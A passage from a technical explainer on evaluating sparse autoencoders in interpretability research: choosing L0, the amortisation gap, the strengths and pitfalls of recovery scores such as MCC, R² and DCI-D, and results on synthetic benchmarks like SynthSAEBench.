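One proposed way to find the right L0 is to train autoencoders at a range of L0s and compute the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. Atoms that mix true components often share some of them, which tends to raise this average. In the toy data, the average was lowest at the true L0. In layers of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when the L0 fell below about 200. The latents were also most useful for detecting known concepts at an L0 of about 200. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

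This remedy requires training many autoencoders instead of one, and it may not give a precise answer. Some curves were nearly flat over a wide range, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. The measure also depends on the true directions having little overlap, which may not hold for related concepts. There may also be no single correct L0, since at 750 some latents in Gemma seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU autoencoders have a separate threshold for each latent, which may explain why they did better at high L0.

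If an L0 of 200 is about right for Gemma-2-2b, recovery is also harder than it would seem from smaller L0s. With 32,768 atoms and 200 active, recovery needs about 2,291 dimensions by the full formula from Section 3, and the model has only 2,304.

### An encoder too simple for its dictionary

The last problem remains even when every atom is correct. A classical sparse search solves a new optimisation problem for each activation, whereas an autoencoder learns one encoder and applies it to every input. This is called amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best sparse codes the dictionary permits. As *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains, the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation.

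*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the usual encoder is not expressive enough if there are more components than dimensions and at least two can be active together. Multiplying the encoder matrix E by the true dictionary D gives G = ED, where Gᵢⱼ is the input that latent i receives when component j is active with strength 1.

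1. When component i is active alone, latent i must return its strength, so Gᵢᵢ = 1.
2. When component j joins it, latent i must still return the same value, so Gᵢⱼ = 0.
3. If every pair can occur together, all the off-diagonal entries are zero. G is then the identity matrix, which has rank N.
4. But every signal passes through a layer with m dimensions, so the rank of G is at most m, which is less than N.

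Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the encoder must get some strengths wrong. The proof is for a ReLU, but the same reasoning applies to TopK and JumpReLU, because they also pass the values of active latents through unchanged.

The theorem requires exact strengths for every possible code. An encoder can still be accurate on most inputs, so the theorem doesn't contradict others that guarantee approximate recovery with high probability on random data. It also allows for components that never occur together, whose entries in G can be negative because the ReLU sets the resulting negative values to zero. The theorem concerns the codes, so it is compatible with the proof by Chen and colleagues that training can recover the directions.

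O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 components in eight dimensions, three active at a time. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer achieved an MCC nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder, and a search for each input did best. Eight dimensions are fewer than the ten given by the rule of thumb in Section 3, so some of the error probably comes from missing information. This is less of a concern in a larger test with 1,000 components, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions, because the rule gives only 157. The researchers trained both encoders directly on the true codes in that test, and the standard one fell slightly further behind than in the small test.

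One remedy is to keep the trained dictionary and run a search on each input. This needs no retraining but makes every later use slower. If the encoder picks the right latents, a faster option is to recompute only their strengths by least squares. This would correct (1, 1, 0) to (2, 2, 0) in the first section's example.

The other remedy is a more powerful encoder. O'Neill and colleagues found that, for one layer of GPT-2, adding a hidden layer of 8,448 units to the encoder reduced the normalised reconstruction error from 0.061 to 0.055 and used fewer active latents. The median score for how well an automatic description predicted a latent's activity rose from about 0.6 to 0.83. But the share of dead latents also rose, from 11% to 22%, and the larger encoder needs more computation.

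Some researchers also worry that a powerful encoder will extract features that the network doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues reply that activations result from many layers of computation, so limiting the encoder to one simple step is too restrictive. Their interpretability scores can't show whether the network uses the extracted features, because a latent can be easy to describe without being part of what the network computes.

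## Choose a score and learn how it fails

In an artificial test, the assessor knows the true components, so a single number can summarise how well a method recovered them. But the verdict can depend on which score the assessor chooses. For one simple encoder described below, three common scores are 0.89, 1 and 0.08. Many researchers still report only one. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine on R² and two on a score called DCI.

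### Comparing directions

Scores for directions start from a table of similarities. With N true directions dᵢ and N̂ learned atoms d̂ⱼ, all of length 1, each entry is the cosine between one direction and one atom:

Sᵢⱼ = dᵢ · d̂ⱼ

The simplest summary is the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which takes the largest entry for each true direction and averages the results:

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ

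Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* uses this score because even a perfect autoencoder learns its atoms in an arbitrary order. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) still uses it, on a network layer with 8,192 neurons whose vectors are known.

MMCS takes each maximum separately, so one atom can be the best match for several true directions. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the learned atoms are (0.707, 0.707, 0) and (0, 0, 1):

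| True direction | Cosine with (0.707, 0.707, 0) | Cosine with (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.71 | 0 |

The MMCS is 0.71, although one atom is an equal mixture and the other is irrelevant.

The MCC on directions prevents this sharing by allowing each atom to match only one true direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define it for their benchmark as

MCC = (1/min(N, N̂)) Σ |Sᵢⱼ|, summed over the matched pairs

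where the matching is the one that makes the sum as large as possible. In the example, one true direction gets the mixed atom and the other gets the irrelevant one, so the MCC is (0.71 + 0)/2 = 0.35.

Pairing the closest vectors first doesn't always give the best matching. If one direction has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with two atoms, and another has cosines of 0.8 and 0.1 with the same atoms, matching the 0.9 pair first leaves the other pair at 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The other matching averages 0.8. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without trying every one.

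The two scores are often closer than in this example. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares dictionaries from separate training runs on a real model and reports that the average of the maxima was only slightly higher than the average after one-to-one matching. Where a latent had a closer counterpart than its match, that counterpart was already matched to another latent. A large gap between the scores is therefore a warning that atoms are being shared.

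*Group-SAE* (2024) points out that the MMCS also depends on which dictionary the maximum runs over. If a dictionary contains every true direction plus 1,000 random atoms, the MMCS is 1 when we average over the true directions, but much lower when we average over the atoms.

MMCS normally uses the signed cosine, so it gives no credit to an atom pointing exactly opposite to the true component, while MCC uses the absolute value and gives that atom full credit. The signed version is more appropriate for a ReLU autoencoder, because its latents can't take negative values to reverse the atom.

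Both scores are averages, so 0.55 could mean that every component has a match at 0.55, or that half have a match at 1 and half at 0.1. The dictionary has recovered components only in the second case, so an assessor should also look at the distribution of match scores across components.

Finally, even random atoms have an MMCS above zero. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, which has 16,384 true directions in 768 dimensions, a true direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. A random dictionary would score about the same, which is low enough to ignore. The problem is worse in small toy models, where 4,096 random atoms in 20 dimensions would score about 0.7.

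### What the divisor hides

The MCC formula divides by the smaller of N and N̂, so when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are components, the unmatched components don't lower the score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training dictionaries with 4,096 latents on their 16,384 components. A dictionary of 4,096 exact true directions would score 1 while missing three quarters of the components.

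This choice is defensible, since dictionaries for language models are probably narrower than the number of components, and the score is meant to measure the quality of the latents the dictionary does have. But it can't support a claim that a dictionary has found the network's components. For that, an assessor should divide the same sum by N and by N̂ and report both results:

| Dictionary | Divided by min(N, N̂) | Divided by N | Divided by N̂ |
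|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 exact directions | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 16,384 exact directions and 3,616 useless atoms | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |

The useless atoms in the second row are perpendicular to every true direction, an idealisation that keeps the arithmetic simple.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report uniqueness, the number of different true directions that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. It falls when many latents duplicate one component, but a high value is little evidence of recovery by itself. If each of 4,096 latents were matched at random to one of 16,384 directions, the matches would include about 3,620 different directions, for a uniqueness of 0.88.

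### Comparing strengths

The MCC on activations replaces the cosine with a correlation across inputs. Ahuja and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Run the encoder on a sample of inputs with known component strengths.
2. Compute the correlation between each true strength and each latent.
3. Take absolute values.
4. Find the one-to-one matching with the highest average, and report that average.

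Correlations don't change when a latent is rescaled, and the matching removes the effect of order, so the score suits claims of recovery up to permutation and rescaling.

Khemakhem and colleagues say that transforming each component separately also leaves the MCC unchanged, but this is true only for linear transformations. Their example has two independent quantities, x₁ and x₂, and latents x₂² and x₁², which they call perfectly correlated after reordering. The correlation between x₁ and its square is 0.97 if x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, but zero if x₁ is uniform between −1 and 1. Using ranks instead of values (Spearman correlation) solves the problem for increasing functions. For example, the ordinary correlation between a normally distributed strength and its cube is 0.77, but the rank correlation is 1.

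R² allows a linear mixture. A regression predicts each true strength from all the latents together, and the score on inputs not used to fit the regression is

R² = average over i of [1 − (mean squared error for zᵢ)/(variance of zᵢ)]

This is different from explained variance, which some papers also call R². Explained variance compares the reconstructed activations with the original ones and doesn't involve the true components. It equals 1 in the earlier examples of perfect reconstruction with wrong atoms, so it can't measure recovery.

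DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and researchers often report only the disentanglement part, DCI-D. A model again predicts each true strength from the latents, and the assessor records how important each latent was for each prediction. If a share pᵢ of a latent's importance goes to component i, that latent's score is

D = 1 + (1/ln N) Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The overall score is the average of the latents' scores, weighted by their importance. A latent that matters for only one component scores 1, and a latent that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The score falls quickly as importance spreads across components. With two components, a latent with 90% of its importance on one of them scores only 0.53.

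Completeness reverses the comparison and measures whether each component depends on few latents. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

### Comparing when latents fire

For some claims it matters only whether a latent fires on the right inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector for the true component closest to its atom, and compute:

- precision, the share of the latent's firings on which the component is active
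- recall, the share of the component's appearances on which the latent fires
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a component is active on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and its latent fires on 80 inputs, 60 of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. Accuracy would be misleading because it is 99.4% for this latent but would still be 99% for a latent that never fired.

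These scores can reveal errors that direction scores miss. In the earlier absorption example, the atom for "dog" is exactly right, so its cosine is 1, but the latent doesn't fire for dachshunds. If one dog in five is a dachshund, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.89.

F1 also misses some failures. The benchmark averages it over latents, so components without a latent don't affect the score, and several latents can detect the same component. Common components are easy to detect by accident. A latent that fires on every input has an F1 of 0.57 for a component active on 40% of them. F1 also doesn't measure how strongly a latent fires or how it affects the network, and measuring that effect requires a causal test.

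### Testing the scores themselves

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores without training an autoencoder. They drew true strengths at random, computed the latents from them with a formula they chose, and scored those latents. Any wrong result therefore had to come from the score. Most of their experiments used five components, 1,000 samples and five random seeds.

They judged each score by the four requirements listed in Section 2:

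| Requirement | MCC on activations | R² | DCI-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation among components has no effect | Fails | Meets | Partly meets |
| The score falls if and only if information is lost | Fails | Partly meets | Partly meets |
| Extra latents that add no information have no effect | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Unrelated latents score about zero | Fails | Meets | Partly meets |

Two less common scores they tested, one based on mutual information and one on conditional independence, didn't fully meet any of the requirements. Their overview of the results lists R² as meeting the third requirement, which contradicts the table. R² was stable for linear latents but dropped sharply when they added nonlinear ones, so whether it meets the requirement depends on which encoders are included.

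### Correlated components

A two-component example shows how correlation misleads the MCC. Let the latents be 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂, where both strengths have variance 1 and their correlation is r. The covariance of z₁ with the first latent is 2 + r, and that latent's variance is 5 + 4r, so their correlation is

(2 + r)/√(5 + 4r)

By symmetry, z₂ has the same correlation with the second latent, so this is also the MCC:

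| r | Correlation of z₁ with 2z₁ + z₂ (the MCC) | Correlation of z₁ with z₁ + 2z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The encoder is the same in every row, but the MCC rises to 0.99 because the components become hard to tell apart. Even the 0.89 for independent components makes the latents look less mixed than they are. Its square is about 0.79, which means that about 20% of each latent's variance comes from the wrong component.

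In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, correlation between components raised the MCC of encoders that mix them to as much as 0.97. An encoder can even lose a component and still score well. If both latents equal z₁ + z₂, the two components can't be separated, but the MCC is still 0.97 when the correlation between z₁ and z₂ is 0.9.

Correlation between the components can lower the MCC of a mixed encoder as well as raise it. Joshi and colleagues state that the MCC approaches 1 as r approaches 1 or −1, except when both latents are z₁ + z₂, which cancels as r approaches −1. But the exception applies whenever a latent's weights cancel, even if the encoder is invertible. For example, with the latents z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, the MCC falls from 0.71 at r = 0 to 0.60 at r = 0.9, and approaches 0.5 as r approaches 1. It falls because the second latent retains only the small difference between the components,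 which is almost uncorrelated with either of them.

R² is constant in all the rows of the table, but only because it can't detect mixing. Since

z₁ = (2 × first latent − second latent)/3

a regression recovers z₁ exactly, and R² is 1 for any r below 1. It would also be 1 if each latent tracked a single component. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² when components are correlated, but this is good advice only if the claim is that the latents contain the components in some linear mixture.

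DCI-D errs in the other direction, scoring mixed encoders too low. If we measure importance by the size of the regression weights, each latent has two thirds of its importance on one component and one third on the other, which gives a score of 0.08. Joshi and colleagues also found that DCI-D was near zero even when mixing was moderate, which makes a mixed encoder hard to distinguish from one that has learned nothing.

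The assessor has better options in an artificial test. They can score the trained encoder on new data in which the components vary independently, although the encoder may behave differently on such data. They can also regress each latent on all the true strengths. For the first latent, this gives weights of 2 and 1 at every r below 1, which shows the mixing directly. Direction scores also avoid the problem, because they don't depend on which components occur together in the test data.

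### Lost components and extra latents

To test the second requirement, Joshi and colleagues built encoders that reproduced some of ten components perfectly and dropped the rest. With independent components, the MCC was 1.0 even when the encoder kept only one of the ten, because it covers only matched pairs. R² roughly equaled the share of components kept, so it was about 0.1 in that case.

Results conflict on whether DCI-D detects missing components, so it is not a safe test for them. Joshi and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 with enough data no matter how many components are missing, because a component that no latent predicts has no importance and drops out of the average. But one of their plots shows it declining steadily as components disappear. The difference may come from how the software scales importance, since some methods make each component's importances add up to 1 even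 when the predictions are worthless.

Dropping a redundant component should not lower the score. R² and DCI-D stayed near 1 when the encoder dropped a component that was the cube of another. But both fell when the dropped component depended on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance, even though no information had been lost. The MCC was 1 in both cases, but it would also have been 1 if the encoder had dropped a component that wasn't redundant.

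Extra latents can make a score too low or too high. In one design, several latents together encoded each component. For example, two latents encoded its sine and cosine, or each latent fired for a different part of its range. Every component could be fully recovered from its group of latents, but the MCC fell from about 0.85 with two latents per component to about 0.65 with ten, while DCI-D stayed near 1. An autoencoder that tiles a manifold, as described in Section 2, would get a low MCC for the same reason.

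DCI-D was the misleading score when the latents were linear mixtures of all the components. It rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per component to about 0.80 with ten, even though the latents were just as mixed. The MCC can also rise, because a larger set of random mixtures is more likely to include one dominated by a given component. Only simple rescaled copies left every score unchanged.

Joshi and colleagues therefore advise using several scores for wide dictionaries and comparing them with those of an encoder that has as many latents as components. A high DCI-D with a low MCC could mean that components are spread over separate groups of latents, or that the dictionary's width has inflated DCI-D.

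### What pure noise scores

Latents that have nothing to do with the components should score zero, but the MCC picks the best match for each component, and some latents will match by chance. Joshi and colleagues derive how large this effect should be. Over n samples, the correlation between two unrelated quantities is roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. The largest of N̂ such correlations is about

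√(2 ln N̂ / n)

They compare this formula with the scores of random latents:

| N̂/n | Samples for ten latents | Reported MCC | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

They conclude from these results that the MCC is unreliable when there is more than one latent for every ten samples. R² stayed near zero throughout because they computed it on held-out samples. DCI-D was moderately inflated.

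The rule does not follow from the formula, which depends on (ln N̂)/n, not N̂/n. The values in the last column are correct only for ten latents. With 4,096 latents and 40,960 samples, the ratio is still 0.1, but the formula gives 0.02.

The reported scores are also too high for the derivation to explain. With ten latents and 20 samples, the best of ten chance correlations averages about 0.42, and one-to-one matching can't beat that on average. The reported score is 0.83. The derivation assumes many more latents than components, but the reported scores are for equal numbers, which should make the scores lower. Joshi and colleagues suggest that heavy tails in the exact distribution add to the gap. The t-statistic they cite has heavy tails, but the correlation itself can't exceed 1 and has lighter tails than a normal distribution.

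A smaller sample could explain the gap. With ten latents, computing the MCC on only a fifth of the samples would give scores close to the reported ones. Joshi and colleagues hold out a fifth of the data for testing, but they describe this only for scores that train a predictor.

The rule and the formula differ greatly for a realistic dictionary. With 4,096 latents and 500 samples, N̂/n is 8.2, which is 82 times the recommended limit. The formula gives a score of only 0.18 for noise, although the table might suggest a score close to 1. By the formula's estimate, an MCC of 0.8 would be far above chance.

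But the formula's estimate can be much too low for sparse latents. Suppose a component is active on only one of the 500 samples, and each of the 4,096 latents also fires on one sample chosen at random. About eight latents will fire on the same sample as the component, and each will have a correlation of exactly 1 with it. Joshi and colleagues tested only dense random latents, with uniform or normal values.

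Neither the rule nor the formula can therefore replace simulating the noise score. The simplest way to simulate it is to shuffle the latents' outputs among the inputs, so that the latents' outputs for one input are compared with the components for another. This preserves the number of latents, how often they fire and how they correlate with each other, but removes their link to the components. The assessor then repeats the whole calculation, including the matching, on many shuffles and reports the results next to the real score.

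It also helps to choose the matching on one half of the samples and compute the correlations on the other, as Khemakhem and colleagues did in their image experiments. A latent that matched by chance in the first half is unlikely to match again in the second. For dense latents and 500 samples, this would lower the noise score from about 0.18 to 0.05.

### Matching the score to the claim

Some researchers already choose the score according to the claim. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses the MCC to test a theorem about single components, and R² after alignment to test one about subspaces. The table extends this approach to the claims that people make about dictionaries:

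| Claim | Setting | Score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictionary contains the true directions | Known directions | MCC on directions | The sum divided by N and by N̂, and the score of a random dictionary |
| Every true direction has an atom close to it | Dictionary wider than the truth | MMCS | The MCC, to detect shared atoms |
| Each latent follows one component | Independent components, about as many latents as components | MCC on activations | The score after shuffling, and the number of unmatched components |
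| Each latent follows one component | Correlated components | Weights from regressing each latent on all components | The MCC on data with independent components |
| Each component has its own group of latents | Several latents per component | DCI-D with a nonlinear predictor | R² with the same predictor, and the DCI-D of an equally wide mixed encoder |
| The latents contain the components in some linear mixture | Any correlation short of redundancy | R² on held-out samples | A statement that it doesn't test single latents |
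| A latent fires when its component is present | Sparse components | Precision, recall and F1 | The F1 of a latent that always fires, and the number of components without a latent |

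## Build a test with known components and read its results

Every score in the previous section requires a list of true components, and the simplest way to get one is to generate the data. The designer picks the directions, decides which components are active on each input and how strongly, and adds them up. The autoencoder is trained only on the sums, so the designer can compare what it learned with the true components. The results depend heavily on the test's design. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders rank first of five architectures in one published test and near the bottom of four in another.

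### The test from 2022

Conjecture's early test of the L1 autoencoder already used correlated components that fired at different rates. The 512 components were random directions in 256 dimensions. For each input, the researchers drew correlated random numbers, converted them into firing probabilities that fell exponentially from the first component to the last, and used those probabilities to sample which components fired. Each active component got a random strength between 0 and 1.

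When the autoencoder had as many latents as components, it recovered the directions almost completely with a penalty coefficient between about 0.03 and 0.3. Dictionaries up to eight times as wide did nearly as well but needed larger coefficients, probably because the penalty was averaged over all latents, so adding inactive ones diluted it.

The researchers took this as a sign that a large enough dictionary would recover a network's components. But their results on a small language model looked quite different from those on the artificial data. The artificial data also had only two components per dimension, fewer than people suspect language models have, and it had no hierarchy.

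### Building SynthSAEBench-16k

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger test with more of the structure that causes trouble in language models. Their toolkit can generate many kinds of data, and the standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, works as follows:

1. Draw 16,384 random directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions, then push them apart slightly with 100 steps of optimisation.
2. Give each component a firing rate, from 40% of inputs for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest. The rates fall roughly with the square root of a component's rank, a gentler version of Zipf's law for word frequencies.
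3. For each input, draw one Gaussian number per component, with some correlation between them, and switch a component on if its number exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.25 for a rate of 40% and 3.29 for a rate of 0.05%.
4. Give each active component a strength from another Gaussian, with a mean of 5 for the most common components falling to 4 for the rarest. Replace negative strengths with zero.
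5. Apply the hierarchy. There are 128 trees with three levels below the root and four children per parent, which makes 128 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 10,880 components. Switch off every child whose parent is off. If several siblings are on, keep one at random. Then scale the child's strength by how strong its parent is compared with the parent's average.
6. Multiply each direction by its strength, add the results, and add a small constant offset.

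About 34 components are active on an average input. The activations have an average length of 28, which matches a layer of the language model Pythia-160M.

The hierarchy would make children fire too rarely without a correction. Suppose a parent should fire on 10% of inputs and each of its four children on 1%. Each child should then fire in 10% of the cases where the parent does. But siblings suppress each other, so the generator raises that 10% to 13%. Each child then fires on about 1.07% of inputs, which is close enough to the 1% target.

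The correlations in step 3 are weak. With the standard settings, the Gaussian numbers of two components typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. When the correlation is positive, two components that each fire on 1% of inputs fire together about 1.4 times as often as expected by chance. The trees produce much stronger dependence because a child never fires without its parent.

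Each choice makes a particular failure possible:

| Design choice | What it tests |
|---|---|
| 21 times as many directions as dimensions | Whether the method can separate overlapping directions |
| Firing rates from 40% to 0.05% | Whether it finds rare components |
| Correlated Gaussian numbers | Whether latents mix components that tend to occur together |
| Parents and children | Whether a parent's latent still fires when a child is present (absorption) |
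| Mutually exclusive siblings | Whether latents pick up negative amounts of components that never occur together |
| Varying strengths | Whether a weak component can be told from interference |
| Only 4,096 latents | Whether latents stay clean when most components have none (hedging) |

The last row describes the autoencoder, not the data. Training an autoencoder on the recommended 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end GPU.

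A test also needs controls. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) added several to SynthSAEBench. A "perfect oracle", whose atoms are the 4,096 most common true directions and whose codes are the true strengths, must score 1. Autoencoders with random weights or shuffled decoder rows must score badly. If any control fails, there is a problem with the score or its implementation.

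### Checking that the test can be passed

Low recovery means little if the data don't allow recovery, so it is worth applying Section 3's rule of thumb, 2k ln(N/k) dimensions for k active components out of N, before reading any results. Here is the rule for SynthSAEBench, for the artificial test of Korznikov and colleagues, and for the Linear Representation Bench that Tang and colleagues used to test feature anchoring:

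| Test | Components | Active on average | Dimensions needed | Dimensions available | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Representation Bench | 1,000 | 10 | 92 | 768 | 16,000 |
| SynthSAEBench-16k | 16,384 | 34 | 420 | 768 | 4,096 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 203 | 100 | 3,200 |

SynthSAEBench is well within the limit. An input would need about 70 active components to reach it, which should almost never happen. Korznikov and colleagues' test has 100 dimensions, half as many as it needs. With 100 dimensions, the rule allows only about eight active components.

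They chose 32 components per dimension because autoencoders for language models often have that many latents per dimension. But they shrank the space while keeping a fairly large number of components active, which makes the toy problem harder than the real one. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, they trained dictionaries with 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, with typically 160 latents active. If the model had that many components, the rule would require about 1,960 dimensions, fewer than the 2,304 available.

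A rough calculation shows how the shortage affects a simple encoder. If all strengths are 1 and the encoder projects the activation onto the true atoms, the other active components add random interference to each projection, with a standard deviation of about √(20/100) = 0.45. Of the 3,180 inactive components, about 40 will have a projection above 1 by chance. If the encoder keeps the 20 largest projections, only about seven will belong to active components. In SynthSAEBench, the interference is about √(34/768) = 0.21, and the same procedure with all the true atoms would correctly identify about 30 of the 34 active components.

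This does not make the test of Korznikov and colleagues impossible. The spark of 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions is 101, so codes with up to 50 active components are still unique, and an unlimited search could find them. More importantly, the rule applies to finding the code for a single activation, whereas a direction can be learned from millions of activations. In the calculation above, projections large enough to make the top 20 occur about 1.5 times as often along a true direction as along a random one. This difference is a weak signal on any one input, but training can accumulate it across many inputs.

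One architecture finds the directions in this test, as the results below show, so the data contain enough information to recover them even though the other architectures miss them. The rule does imply that an architecture can find good directions here and still produce poor codes, and that results from such a crowded space may not carry over to less crowded ones.

### Results with independent components

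Korznikov and colleagues generated components that fire independently, with strengths that vary moderately around 1. They gave every autoencoder the correct width and the correct L0, so neither too few latents nor a wrong sparsity setting can explain a failure. They then measured the cosine between each true direction and the nearest atom.

When every component fired at the same rate, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had an atom with a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. TopK differs from BatchTopK only in enforcing its limit on active atoms for each input separately. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this stricter rule leaves training less room to find alternative solutions, which is plausible, but they didn't test that explanation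 separately.

They also varied the components' firing rates from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the components and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These percentages count rare and common components equally. With this distribution of rates, the most common 9% of components produce about 59% of all firings, which helps explain how an autoencoder can miss nine components in ten and still reconstruct the data fairly well. The most common 43% produce almost 99% of the firings. If the 43% that TopK recovered are roughly these, it missed only components that hardly ever appear. That would be close to success for a claim about what the network usually represents, but a failure for a claim that the dictionary would contain some rare but important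 concept.

The Linear Representation Bench is much easier in most respects. Its components are independent and equally common, no two directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1, and the dictionary has 16 latents for every component. TopK and BatchTopK both recovered about 85% of the components (Section 5), and Matryoshka recovered 83.7%. The large gap between TopK and the other two methods disappears when there is plenty of room, which suggests that the gap depends on crowding.

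ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders recovered no components on this benchmark. Their average best similarities were 0.205 and 0.237, and 16,000 random directions would score about 0.15. Both architectures can recover components in other tests. Conjecture's ReLU autoencoder succeeded with twice as many components as dimensions when its penalty was in the right range, and JumpReLU does well on SynthSAEBench. The failure on this benchmark could be due to an unsuitable penalty or to scoring encoder rows instead of atoms, and the published results don't show which.

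### Results on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. The 4,096 most common components have a true L0 of about 25, so that is the natural setting for a dictionary of this width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report these scores for it:

| Architecture | F1 | MCC on directions | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
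| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Results differ by at most 0.005 between seeds, so the ranking is not noise. The architecture with the best reconstruction has the worst F1, so someone choosing by explained variance would pick the wrong one. Matryoshka has the best latents but nearly the worst reconstruction.

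Matryoshka's lead depends partly on L0. At an L0 of 20, the F1 of BatchTopK and JumpReLU rises to 0.82, against 0.86 for Matryoshka, and BatchTopK has a slightly higher MCC. At an L0 of 15, many Matryoshka latents almost stop firing, and Matryoshka's scores drop. For all architectures, latents at a higher L0 miss their components less often but fire more often when those components are absent.

To find out how good a detector could be, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression for each of the 4,096 most common components, using the true labels. These supervised probes had an average F1 of 0.974. Each probe is a weighted sum and a threshold, as simple as a latent of an ordinary autoencoder. So a readout this simple can extract the information from the activations, but the autoencoders fail to learn it without labels. Autoencoders also do worse than probes on real language models,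 which is one of the main complaints about them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping all 16,384 components. With fewer dimensions, the components' directions overlap more, and every architecture except Matching Pursuit explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell.

In a small space, some atom always fits the remainder of the activation quite well by chance. The best of 4,096 random atoms accounts for about 6% of the squared length of a random remainder in 256 dimensions, 2% in 768 and 1% in 1,536. These chance gains add up over the 25 choices made for each input. Accurate codes would be hard to find at 256 dimensions anyway, because the rule of thumb calls for 420.

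Chanin and Garriga-Alonso infer that more expressive encoders can easily overfit, which might explain why simple ones are so hard to beat. This is hard to reconcile with the amortisation gap from Section 5, which is an argument for better encoders. A later experiment suggests that the problem is specific to Matching Pursuit. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026; Chanin is a co-author) tested BeFOND, a method with no trained encoder, on SynthSAEBench. For each input, BeFOND guesses which components are present and then revises all the guesses together, so that evidence for one component lowers the estimates for others that overlap with it. Matching Pursuit also subtracts what it has explained, but it can't undo an early choice that turns out to be wrong.

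BeFOND recovered the dictionary better than the autoencoders did, and its advantage grew as the directions overlapped more, whereas Matching Pursuit's shrank. BeFOND's advantage comes partly from its search and partly from correcting its dictionary updates so that atoms for rare components are learned as fast as those for common ones. Vafaii and colleagues cite other experiments in which replacing only the encoder of a trained autoencoder with a search failed to close the gap, because the dictionary was poor. An assessor who finds bad codes should therefore check the atoms before concluding that the encoder is at fault.

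### Why the tests rank architectures differently

It would be natural to put the conflicting results for Matryoshka down to the data. SynthSAEBench has hierarchies, which Matryoshka autoencoders are designed for, and the data of Korznikov and colleagues have none. But Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka still came last:

| Architecture | MMCS with 20 active latents | MMCS with 100 active latents |
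|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Since the data are the same and the verdicts are opposite, the explanation must lie in the autoencoders or the scores. One difference is dictionary width. A dictionary with 4,096 atoms can't reach an MMCS of 0.83 here. At best, each atom would represent four components and have a cosine of about 0.5 with each, because the directions are nearly perpendicular, so the MMCS would be about 0.5. In general, L atoms can't score much above √(L/N) on N nearly perpendicular directions, so a score of 0.83 requires at least 11,000 atoms. Korznikov and colleagues must have used much wider dictionaries than the benchmark recommends, at least for TopK and presumably for all four.

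The scores also differ. MMCS gives a component that fires once in 2,000 inputs as much weight as one that fires on 40% of them, while the MCC in the earlier table ignores the 12,288 unmatched components. Matryoshka's tendency to learn general, common components suits a narrow dictionary, but it doesn't raise its score when rare components count as much as common ones.

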